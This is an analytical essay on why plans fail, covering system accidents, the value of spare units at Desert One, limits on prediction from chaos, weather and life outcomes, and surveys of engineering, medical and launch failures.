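Perrow counts four failures: the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. He calls this kind of accident a *system accident* and says that in a pure case nobody does anything seriously wrong. He also says that system accidents are rare, and that accidents caused by simple component failure are vastly more common and could be prevented.

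Three Mile Island seems a weaker case for inevitability than this suggests. The eight minutes without emergency water added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the damage. More importantly, the President's Commission found that leaving the injection pumps alone would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open, and people in the industry already knew that operators might interfere with them. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had the same make of reactor, and operators there had also wrongly interfered with the injection. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote that this could well have uncovered the core if the plant had been at full power. A regulator and an engineer at another utility also identified the danger, but nobody passed the warning to the plants.

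The accident was largely friction for the operators that morning, because faults interacted faster than they could make sense of them. The industry, however, had a knowledge gap that it could have closed by reasoning, since the record existed and the people who held it knew what it meant.

### Can good organisations escape such accidents?

Researchers led by Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied to Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how they attributed these organisations' safety to habits such as a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify, and deference to the people who know the work. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear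 that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. On this view, faults need not add up to disasters if enough people are looking for them and have the authority to act.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits explain the safety record. The researchers who studied the habits chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had accidents anyway. Those organisations also knew their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Air traffic control is not really tightly coupled, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it matters.

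The sailor's authority to call off a landing depends on similar slack. Calling one off is nearly always safe when the sky around the ship is empty, but at a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The carriers in the study also operated in peacetime and could wait for better weather. So this research is good evidence of what practice and slack can do in familiar work, but little evidence of how an organisation would fare on its first attempt at something new.

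Perrow's argument also has problems. He put nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to such accidents, yet Leveson and colleagues point out that none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

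Their more basic objection is that both sides assume accidents begin when something fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Multiplying the parts' reliabilities would have produced a reassuring figure, because the designers had missed how the parts would affect one another. A sufficiently careful reader of the two specifications could quite possibly have closed that knowledge gap.

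In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson adds that investigators who describe an accident as a chain of failures must choose arbitrarily where the chain begins. Her example is the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A maintenance worker had left out a disk while washing some pipes, but the company had already stopped refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. Leveson argues that if the worker had put the disk in, something else would have caused an accident, and a similar leak had occurred a year earlier. A planner at Bhopal could have anticipated an accident without foreseeing the missing disk, by seeing that the plant no longer had any margin for ordinary mistakes.

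### What spare units buy

The simplest margin is a spare. When a plan needs at least *k* working units and starts with *n*, and the units fail independently, its chance of having enough is

P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every *j* from *k* to *n*.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* units work. If the plan needs every unit, *k* equals *n* and the sum reduces to *p*ⁿ.

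Common-cause failure takes away much of the benefit of a spare. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, one backing up the other. When Challenger launched in cold weather in 1986, the first seal failed, which led the second to fail. Leveson and colleagues argue that the backup also did harm by helping persuade the people in charge that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first seal failed.

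Spares can also introduce faults. Leveson describes flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its computer control system. Every software problem came from the extra system that managed the two versions, and the simpler control software worked perfectly.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this thinking to guards at American nuclear facilities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts advised Congress to add more guards. Sagan argued that this might reduce security, for three reasons. A single fault may defeat all the guards at once, each guard may slack off because others are watching, and managers may take greater risks because they feel protected.

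One common fault is a guard who secretly works for the thieves. Suppose, for illustration, that one guard in 1,000 would do so. A force of 100 then has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one traitor, and a force of 200 has about an 18 percent chance. Each additional guard is a spare for spotting intruders, but every guard must be loyal, just as every step must succeed in a plan with no spares.

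How much this matters depends on the numbers. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn agrees that the problem needs careful thought but points out that Sagan's arguments do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. That seems right. Sagan gives reasons to ask what could defeat all the spares at once, but in some cases nothing likely could.

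Engineers can often do better than adding spares. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safer. They prefer to remove the hazard, separate parts that might interfere with each other, or make mistakes physically impossible, for example with plugs that fit only the right sockets.

### Eight helicopters for Desert One

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the hostages held since Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran the previous November. In the plan for Operation Eagle Claw, eight helicopters would fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a site in the Iranian desert. Transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the rescue troops. The commander had decided that the mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue.

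The best account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), often called the Holloway report. About two hours after takeoff on 24 April, the crew of helicopter 6 got a warning of possible rotor blade failure, landed, and abandoned the aircraft. An hour later the formation flew into a cloud of suspended dust, then a larger and denser one. In the second cloud, helicopter 5 lost several flight instruments and its pilot turned back. Helicopter 2 reached Desert One with a failed hydraulic pump that nobody could repair in time. That left five working helicopters, so the commander called off the mission. During the withdrawal, a helicopter collided with a transport plane and eight men died.

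Sending ten helicopters instead of eight could have greatly reduced the risk of having fewer than six fit to continue at Desert One. Suppose that each helicopter had a 75 percent chance of arriving fit to continue, which is an illustrative figure and not an estimate from the report. If the helicopters failed independently, the risk of falling short would have been about 32 percent with eight and 8 percent with ten.

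A dust cloud breaks the independence assumption because it affects every helicopter on the route. Suppose each helicopter has a 90 percent chance of success on clear nights, which are three in four, and a 30 percent chance on dusty nights. The average is still 75 percent, but the value of spares changes greatly.

| Helicopters sent | Chance of six if they fail independently | Chance of six if one night in four is dusty |
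|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 40% |
| 8 | 68% | 72% |
| 10 | 92% | 76% |
| 12 | 99% | 78% |

Bunched failures improve a plan's chance of success when it has no spares, for the same reason that they helped the 100-step plan, but reduce it when there are several spares. Eight helicopters are nearly always enough on clear nights, and even twelve are rarely enough on dusty nights, so the extra four help very little. A planner worried about dust would do better to send an aircraft ahead to look for it and be ready to wait a night.

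The actual dust was less destructive than in this example. It contributed to the loss of only one helicopter, which also had broken instruments, but it delayed all the others. The planners had allowed a one-hour margin on eight hours of helicopter operations, and the helicopters reached Desert One between 50 and 85 minutes late. Sending more helicopters would not have made up for the lost time in darkness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's reviewers thought that even if all six helicopters that arrived had been fit to fly, leaving so late could have endangered the rest of the mission and led to something worse.

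### What went wrong at each point

The hydraulic failure on helicopter 2 was a plain equipment breakdown. A nut cracked, fluid leaked out, and the pump failed. The instrument failure on helicopter 5 was also a breakdown.

The crew of Helicopter 6 followed normal procedure after a warning that a rotor blade might have lost its pressurised nitrogen. Such a loss can be a sign of a crack, but it can also come from a leaky valve or seal. But this model had flown more than 38,000 hours without a crack of that kind, and all 210 blades the Navy had taken in for inspection or repair were sound, including 43 that had given the same warning. The manufacturer had also calculated that a cracked blade would hold for about 15 hours at 130 knots, and the crew was roughly three hours from Desert One.

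Nobody had given the crew this information, although the same warning had come up in training. The breakdown was real, but a knowledge gap that reasoning could have closed may have turned a minor fault into a lost helicopter. Better-informed pilots might still have chosen not to fly on, because they would have been trusting their lives to the statistics, with more flying to do after Desert One.

There were two gaps in knowledge about the dust. First, the pilots said nobody had told them that dust clouds occur in this part of Iran, although the mission's own weather annex had a table of how often they occurred, by place and month. To protect secrecy, the planners had kept the forecasters away from the pilots and sent weather information through an intelligence officer. Second, nobody knew whether there would be dust on this particular night. The forecast did not predict it and satellite pictures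 could miss it, so only observation could close this gap. A weather plane flying the route ahead of the helicopters would have found the dust.

The pilot of helicopter 5 also didn't know that the weather at Desert One was clear. The crew of the leading transport plane knew, but nobody told him because the helicopters were keeping radio silence. He turned back about 25 minutes before he would have left the dust, and said afterwards that he would probably have gone on if he had known. The mission would then have had a sixth working helicopter at Desert One.

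The mission's spare capacity shrank gradually. The estimated number of helicopters needed rose from four to six, then seven, then eight, as planners added troops and warmer weather reduced how much each helicopter could lift. Eight had been plenty for the original assault force. The reviewers concluded that a planner free of other constraints would have wanted at least ten, or up to twelve based on peacetime records, and that the Nimitz had room for a few more.

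Clear air, a radio message to helicopter 5 or one more sound helicopter might each have been enough to get six working helicopters to Desert One, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the failure. None would have guaranteed a rescue, since most of the plan still lay ahead.

### Planning for faults nobody can name

The planners could not have known that a nut on helicopter 2 would crack that night, but they could know that some helicopters would probably drop out, and they tried to estimate how many. They used 18 months of records for the whole fleet, which seemed to support eight as an acceptable risk. That conclusion is sensitive to the estimated dropout rate, so a modest error could make a thin margin look comfortable. If each helicopter had a 90 percent chance of staying in service instead of 75 percent, eight would have given a 96 percent chance of still having at least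 six.

A 1974 study of reactor safety gave similar estimates for nuclear power, though it did not predict which valve would stick at which plant. The President's Commission noted that, on the study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 reactor-years American plants had already run. The regulator had made no systematic use of the study.

Providing for such faults has drawbacks, and at Desert One a precaution against one problem could make another worse. More helicopters would have reduced the fuel reserve in the desert and left more aircraft to abandon in Iran. Waiting for more training or better weather would have meant shorter nights and hotter air, which would have required still more helicopters. Secrecy was the greatest constraint. It discouraged the planners from adding helicopters, holding a full rehearsal or sending a weather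 plane, and it kept the radios silent.

The reviewers believed that the planners could have done most of these things without giving the mission away, though they admitted they were judging with hindsight. The Iranians did not discover the operation until the Americans had left. But the need for secrecy makes spare capacity harder to arrange, because every spare aircraft, rehearsal and radio call increases the risk of being noticed.

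## How far ahead chance and opponents let anyone predict

The forecasters for Operation Eagle Claw missed the dust clouds over the Iranian desert, though a weather plane flying ahead that night would have found them. A month earlier, probably no forecaster could have predicted those particular clouds. The prediction horizon lies somewhere between those two times, and depends on how fast small errors grow.

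### Why better measurement buys so little time

In some systems, two starting states that are too similar to tell apart soon lead to quite different results. Mathematicians call this *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, and they call a system *chaotic* if it behaves this way while following fixed laws with no randomness. Even when the laws are known, prediction fails because nobody can measure the starting state exactly and the error keeps multiplying.

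Suppose the error doubles at each step. An error of size *e* becomes *e* × 2ⁿ after *n* steps, and the forecast becomes useless when this reaches some size *E*. The horizon is therefore

*n* = log₂(*E*/*e*).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000. That extends the horizon by log₂(1,000) steps, or about ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by only about 20 steps.

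*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example with three disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is at least 5 cm. Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the direction its surface faces differs by an angle of at least *d*/*R* between the points where the balls hit. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls' paths diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart, which is at least five times *d*.

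An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the middle may miss it. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Improving that precision a millionfold, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine more bounces.

For a steel ball weighing about 80 grams, the limit set by quantum mechanics is much finer than the size of an atom, which Heninger treats as the quantum limit. Quantum mechanics alone would allow someone to predict roughly 22 bounces. But the ball and disks are made of atoms, so no one could machine them that smoothly. Even ten million times more precision would have added only ten bounces to the prediction.

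### Whether war behaves like this

Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argues that war is unpredictable for similar reasons and that Clausewitz understood this. His argument rests on nonlinearity, one of Watts's three roots of general friction. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole equals the sum of its parts, so an analyst can solve each part separately and add up the answers.

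War as Clausewitz described it follows neither rule. He wrote that when two states are tense enough, a slight quarrel can set off an explosion. Losing a major battle also does more damage than its size suggests, because discouraged soldiers abandon their weapons or desert, which discourages the rest. He compared the two sides to wrestlers, who get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight, so a war can't be understood by adding up what each side would do alone.

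Clausewitz also said that a theory of war must hover between passion, chance and policy like an object suspended between three magnets. Beyerchen points out that a real pendulum released over three magnets darts between them in a long, intricate path that nobody can reproduce, even though it obeys Newton's laws.

Beyerchen draws on the mathematician Henri Poincaré to distinguish three kinds of chance. The first comes from very many small causes acting at once. Their effects settle into stable averages, so planners can estimate how many helicopters will drop out but not which ones. The second comes from a cause too small to notice that grows into a large effect, as in pinball. The third appears when parts of the world that people study separately affect each other. The result looks like luck but is a knowledge gap, like the bump that SpaceX left out of its slosh simulations.

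Beyerchen makes a good case that this is how Clausewitz thought. The paper is weaker evidence about war itself, because it has no measurements of how fast errors grow during a campaign, and a prediction horizon can't be calculated without that rate. Nonlinear systems are also not all chaotic. A rout feeds on itself, but its outcome is easy to predict once it has started. Clausewitz also thought some relations in war were fairly regular. He expected, for instance, that the less a state demanded, the less effort its enemy would make to refuse, at least when popular passions were low. So the prediction horizon in war is probably long for some questions and very short for others.

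### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

Heninger's pinball calculation is part of a wider investigation with Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson argue that doing many tasks very well requires predicting what will follow from each choice. If the system is chaotic, no amount of intelligence makes those predictions reliable beyond the horizon, so skill at such tasks has a ceiling, which may be low. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than we can, but not the thirteenth.

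The statistics of a chaotic motion may be predictable even when the motion itself is not. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics in people at every scale, from molecules to societies, and accepts that we can predict some human behaviour long in advance.

The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this kind of argument proves too much, because the same steps, applied to a human being instead of a superintelligence, seem to show that people can't carry out plans in a chaotic world, which they plainly do. I think this objection succeeds against anyone who infers that a superintelligence could not achieve much more than we do, but it doesn't change the limit on forecasts.

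Nobody can predict a pinball's thirteenth bounce, yet some people are far better at the game than others. Skilled players' methods are also available in other chaotic systems.

One way is to steer by feedback. A player who can see the ball and nudge it after every bounce needs to predict only one bounce at a time, rather than 12. The table below, calculated from Heninger's growth rate, shows how precisely such a player would have to measure and correct the ball's path to keep the error under 2 cm.

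| Bounces between corrections | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm |
| 2 | 0.8 mm |
| 4 | 0.03 mm |
| 8 | 0.00005 mm |
| 12 | About the width of an atom |

Chaos can even let a player steer a system with little effort, because a small push grows as fast as a small error. But the player must stay in contact with the system, which means seeing its state often and being able to push it before the error outgrows the strength of the push. A player who loses contact for longer than the prediction horizon has to guess again. Radio silence deprived the Eagle Claw commanders of much of this contact.

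Another way is to keep out of the chaotic region. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. This approach works only if there is a predictable route to the goal, the planner knows enough to recognise it, and nobody closes it. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that the designers were trying to restore the chaos.

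People can also choose plans that don't depend on predicting exactly what will happen. A farmer with a barn doesn't need to know which day it will rain. The barn is a form of slack, so it costs money and a common-cause failure can still defeat it. The farmer also has to estimate roughly how much rain will fall, and a change in the climate could make that estimate wrong.

The limit on how far ahead anyone can predict therefore matters most for an agent that must commit early and cannot observe the situation again. If an agent can keep checking and correcting its plan, it may get very far while predicting only a short way ahead.

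### A limit that may have moved: the weather

For decades meteorologists have put the limit of detailed weather forecasting at about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a stronger reason for a limit. Errors grow fastest in small features such as gusts and individual clouds, then spread to large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, all the improvements together could never add more than ten days. Specialists call this the real butterfly effect. It limits prediction more severely than in pinball, where every fivefold improvement in measurement makes one more bounce predictable.

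Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment in 2020 and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, made a small change, and repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

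They did this for 732 starting times, and it cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average and by 77 percent in the worst case. In 61 cases they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days, whereas ordinary forecasts from comparable models fall below it after about nine.

This method requires data on up to 32 days of later weather, so nobody could have used it to make a forecast. It shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from certain starting conditions. These differ from the standard reconstruction by roughly the usual error in such reconstructions. If they are also closer to the truth, then part of the two-week limit was a knowledge gap that only observation could close, and better measurements would allow longer forecasts.

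The adjusted starting conditions might instead just compensate for GraphCast's faults. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. At four days the error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Part of this difference arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted information, but much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast.

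Their follow-up casts more doubt on the 30-day figure. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting conditions. With hindsight, one can apparently fit the weather nearly as well by changing the model as by changing the starting conditions. Fitting a separate correction for each day reduced the error by 87 percent, though this may be partly overfitting. They now say they are less certain that their earlier result reveals a longer limit on predictability in the atmosphere itself.

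They also tried accepting only changes to the starting conditions that improved both models' forecasts. The error reduction from starting conditions alone then fell from 79 to 31 percent in GraphCast but rose from 14 to 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. I take 21 percent as a rough estimate of how much of the error came from not knowing the state of the atmosphere. It could still be too high, because both models were trained on the same reconstruction and may share its errors.

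Another problem with using these models to study the limit is that they lack the real butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this and traces it to training data that leave out small, fast features. Pangu-Weather has versions that advance the forecast by different intervals. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. The one-hour version, when run continuously, shows something much closer to one, and its forecasts are useful for only two days.

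Vonich and Hakim answered that they were comparing GraphCast with the real atmosphere, which includes all the small disturbances. If those disturbances ruined the large pattern within two weeks, no starting conditions should have let the model follow that pattern for a month. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the fit reflects the atmosphere and not the tuning, and their later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

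Machine-learning models, though, can now forecast the weather well from past data alone, which Lorenz and others doubted was possible. One estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years, but today's models train on about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that these models beat the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures with a tiny fraction of the computing power, although they still struggle with unprecedented extremes. Much of the information was already in the archive, so this supposed limit was largely a gap that reasoning could close.

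### Predicting how a child's life will go

Social scientists have no equations for a person's life, so they estimate its predictability by trying to predict it. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades at 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) that the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction technique.

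To predict children's later grades, the teams had 12,942 facts about each child's life up to age nine, and the later grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where guessing the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error into two parts:

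prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among children whose recorded facts are identical. No method can remove it without changing the task, for example by collecting different facts. Learning error is how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for those children, and a better method or more cases can reduce it.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. A boy they call Charles had predicted grades of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had worked that term in the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. A girl they call Lola did better than predicted, at 3.75 instead of 3.04. When her mother's life was in disorder, an elderly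 neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which the survey did not record. Another girl, Hennessey, fought physically with her mother, who sometimes threw her out. Her survey answer was that they were "not very close", the lowest option available.

All three cases count as irreducible error, but only Charles's resembles irreducible chance, since nobody could have recorded the basement when he was nine. A longer survey could have included Lola's neighbour, and a better question could have captured Hennessey's home life. Only observation could have closed those gaps. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue more generally in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that error is irreducible only relative to the information available, and that nobody can know how much better information would help.

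That is fair for life outcomes, but I don't think it holds everywhere. In pinball, we can tell that prediction is limited without trying every instrument, because we know how fast small measurement errors grow.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) explain in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, an earlier version of the study, that collecting more facts about each child reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there are more combinations to learn about from the same number of children. Adding more children reduces learning error but does not change irreducible error. The teams' similar results therefore don't show how much of the error was irreducible, since all the teams may have had too few cases.

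Different information can improve predictions a good deal. *Large language models predict cognition and education* tested language models on childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The models' predictions were close to or better than those based on genetic data or expert assessment. This is one of the more direct comparisons of AI with expert judgement about people, but it covers a single generation in one country and doesn't show that a model could have foreseen Charles's basement.

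### Opponents who adapt or randomise

An enemy, unlike a storm, might change course because somebody has forecast it. Clausewitz thought war differed from the mechanical arts in this way, because in war the will is "directed at an animate object that reacts". He compared war to gambling at cards rather than dice, and in cards the other players are also trying to work out what you will do. Beyerchen adds that an opponent in war may also try to change the rules.

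Suppose a convoy can take either of two equally good roads and an ambusher can watch only one. If the convoy's commander usually takes the north road, a clever ambusher will notice and wait there. But after an ambush or two the commander will change his habits, so by acting on the pattern the ambusher makes it unreliable. In chaotic systems a forecaster can still predict the long-run average, but an opponent who adapts can change that average too.

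If the commander decides by tossing a fair coin each morning, the ambusher will guess right half the time, however intelligent he is. More precise measurement does not help, because there is no decision to discover before the toss. A spy can help only after the coin has landed, so the commander can protect himself by tossing it later or in private.

This doesn't make opponents completely unpredictable, because some choices serve their aims better than others. Suppose that goods sent by the south road arrive worth half as much because the journey is slow, and that an ambushed convoy loses everything. Let *p* be the chance that the commander takes the north road. On average he delivers (1 − *p*)/2 of the full value if the ambusher watches the north road, and *p* if the ambusher watches the south. The commander's safest choice makes these equal, which gives *p* = 1/3. He should take the better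 road only one time in three, because the ambusher has more to gain by watching it.

A skilled ambusher can work out these odds and will watch the north road two times in three. This limits the commander to a third of the full value on average, compared with half if both roads were equally good. The ambusher gains by understanding the commander's situation, without predicting any single trip. He can gain more if the commander randomises badly, for example by avoiding whichever road he used yesterday. He might also find a bridge that both roads cross and wait there, which would make randomising useless.

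Feedback is also less dependable against an opponent. A commander who notices that someone is steering him can push back, whereas a pinball does nothing to undo the player's last nudge. He can do this even if he is less clever than the person steering him, as long as he can see what is happening and respond faster.

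## What causes failures in engineering, spaceflight and medicine

Engineers and doctors seldom face opponents who adapt to them, so their failures show the effects of ignorance, error and chance without an enemy. Investigators have sorted more than 2,000 such failures by cause, and they usually blame people rather than broken parts or bad luck. We can't tell from this whether a smarter planner would have succeeded, because human error includes both a technician forgetting to tighten a bolt and a designer specifying the wrong one. Only the designer's plan would have failed even if everyone had carried it out perfectly.

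### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists divide human error according to whether the plan or its execution went wrong. Donald Norman drew this distinction in the early 1980s, and James Reason later built it into a scheme described in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024). A *slip* is a failure of attention, such as typing the wrong digit. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as leaving out a step. A *mistake* occurs when people do what they meant to do, but the plan was wrong.

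Reason combined this with the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who sorted human performance by how much thought it requires. At the skill level, people carry out practised actions almost without conscious control. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a known procedure, as when an engineer looks up the snow load for a region. At the knowledge level, no procedure fits, and they have to work out what to do from their understanding of the system. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, and mistakes can occur at the other two. Ren adds that errors become rarer as a task demands more thought, but tend to have worse consequences.

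Slips and lapses are execution errors. Rule-level mistakes mostly come from gaps that reasoning could close, because the right rule has already been written down. Knowledge-level mistakes could come from that kind of gap or from one that only testing could close. For example, an engineer using a new glue may have failed to think through what chemists already know about it, or nobody may have tested it in damp air yet.

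Two timber roofs that collapsed in the winter of 2003 illustrate the difference between errors in a design and errors in carrying it out. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano et al., 2007) reports that the roof of a cycling arena at Ballerup in Denmark fell with no snow on it, mainly because the designers had made several errors in analysing the structure, so perfect workmanship would not have saved it. At Jyväskylä in Finland, the roof of an exhibition hall collapsed two weeks after the hall opened, under about a quarter of the snow load required by the Finnish code. The failure began in a joint where only 7 of the 33 dowels were in place.

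The missing dowels were a failure of execution, but an investigator can't tell from the joint alone whether workers forgot them or left them out to save time. Ren, like most writers on the subject, treats a deliberate departure from the plan as a violation, not an error. A more intelligent designer would have produced the same drawing in either case, but having someone count the dowels might have helped.

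### Buildings: knowledge that people had and did not use

Most surveys of structural failures classify them by who made the error or by the project phase in which it occurred. *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures* (1993), by the engineer G. F. Sowers, classifies them by whether the necessary technology existed. Sowers evaluated about 500 failures, largely from his own unpublished investigations. The technology was absent in 12 percent of them. In 33 percent it existed but the people responsible didn't know about it, and in 55 percent they rejected it. Sowers attributed the last two groups, 88 percent of the total, to human shortcomings.

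Rejection is hard to classify. An engineer might skip a soil survey because the client won't pay for one, a known risk that somebody chose to take. Another might skip it after wrongly concluding that the ground is sound, a mistake that a better thinker could have avoided. Sowers's advice to resist "unbalanced pressures" on good engineering suggests that in many cases engineers gave in to pressure over money or time. If so, the most common cause of failure in the collection was neither ignorance nor friction.

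The Swiss engineers Matousek and Schneider studied 800 cases of damage in the 1970s. For 723 of them, they judged how people had treated the hazard that led to the damage. According to Frühwald and colleagues, people had not considered the hazard in 26 percent of these cases, had considered it incorrectly in another 26 percent and had considered it insufficiently in 16 percent. In 22 percent they had considered it and accepted the risk, and the remaining 10 percent were unclear. Accepting a risk can be a good decision even when it ends in damage, so a smarter planner might well have accepted many of the same risks.

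New science would rarely have been needed to prevent structural failures. *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) describes 32 cases gathered over a long career and from interviews with other senior engineers. None involved a new type of failure, and existing structural theory could explain them all. Contractors' errors caused about 60 percent and designers' errors about 40 percent, but designers' errors caused all three cases with the most dangerous potential consequences. Explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting it, and Duckenfield chose cases partly because they held interesting lessons. Irish structures also tend to be smaller and less innovative than those elsewhere, which makes surprises less likely.

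Chance hardly appears as a cause in these records. In a survey by Walker that Frühwald and colleagues reproduce, none of the failures came mainly from an unlucky load or combination of loads. They explain that designers typically plan a roof for a weight of snow that is exceeded only once in 50 years on average, and then add a safety margin. A correctly designed and built roof should therefore survive almost any winter. Because these precautions already protect against most bad luck, most of the remaining failures come from error. Without those margins, the same engineers would lose many more roofs to the weather, so the small share of failures due to chance does not carry over to undertakings with little slack.

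### Diagnoses: facts that nobody put together

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven of the 100 were purely "no-fault" errors, probably the closest anyone has come to counting what Gorovitz and MacIntyre called necessary fallibility.

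In the other 93 cases, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, an average of 5.9 per case. Problems in the organisation around the doctor, such as poor communication and inefficient procedures, contributed to 65 percent of errors, and problems in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74 percent, so nearly half of the cases must have involved both.

The most frequent single cause was *premature closure*, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, but "knowledge" in this study means medical learning. The doctors still lacked the right diagnosis, and the most common thinking problems involved failing to put the available findings together. Reasoning could close that kind of knowledge gap, though the researchers did not classify it as one.

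Some doctors stop looking for other diagnoses because they can't think of any, and some stop because a dozen patients are waiting. How much a cleverer doctor would have helped depends on the reason.

### Rockets: one typing error, several causes

Schultz (2012), in *Spacecraft and Propulsion Technician Error*, reviewed 610 American launches from 1984 to 2011, leaving out secret military ones. Thirty-one failed.

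| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workmanship error | 9 | 29% |
| Component failure | 8 | 26% |
| Design error | 7 | 23% |
| Process error | 4 | 13% |
| Two or more causes | 3 | 10% |

Schultz counts every cause except component failure as human error, which comes to 74 percent of failures, although the abstract gives 76. The boundary between the two categories is not very firm. Component failures include the corroded nut on the first Falcon 1 and a burst combustion chamber on a Delta III, where a change in manufacturing procedure had left pockets of air in the metal. Schultz also says that most component failures came from the extreme conditions of space and that designers should account for these more fully, which would make most of these failures design errors.

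In a NASA study, *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding found an even higher share of human causes. They drew on 54 cases of trouble with rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and attributed 87 percent of the root causes to human factors and less than 9 percent to hardware. Random failure of a part was the only root cause in just one case. Insufficient testing of components or the whole system made up almost 28 percent of the root causes, which suggests that many of the missing facts could be learned only by measurement.

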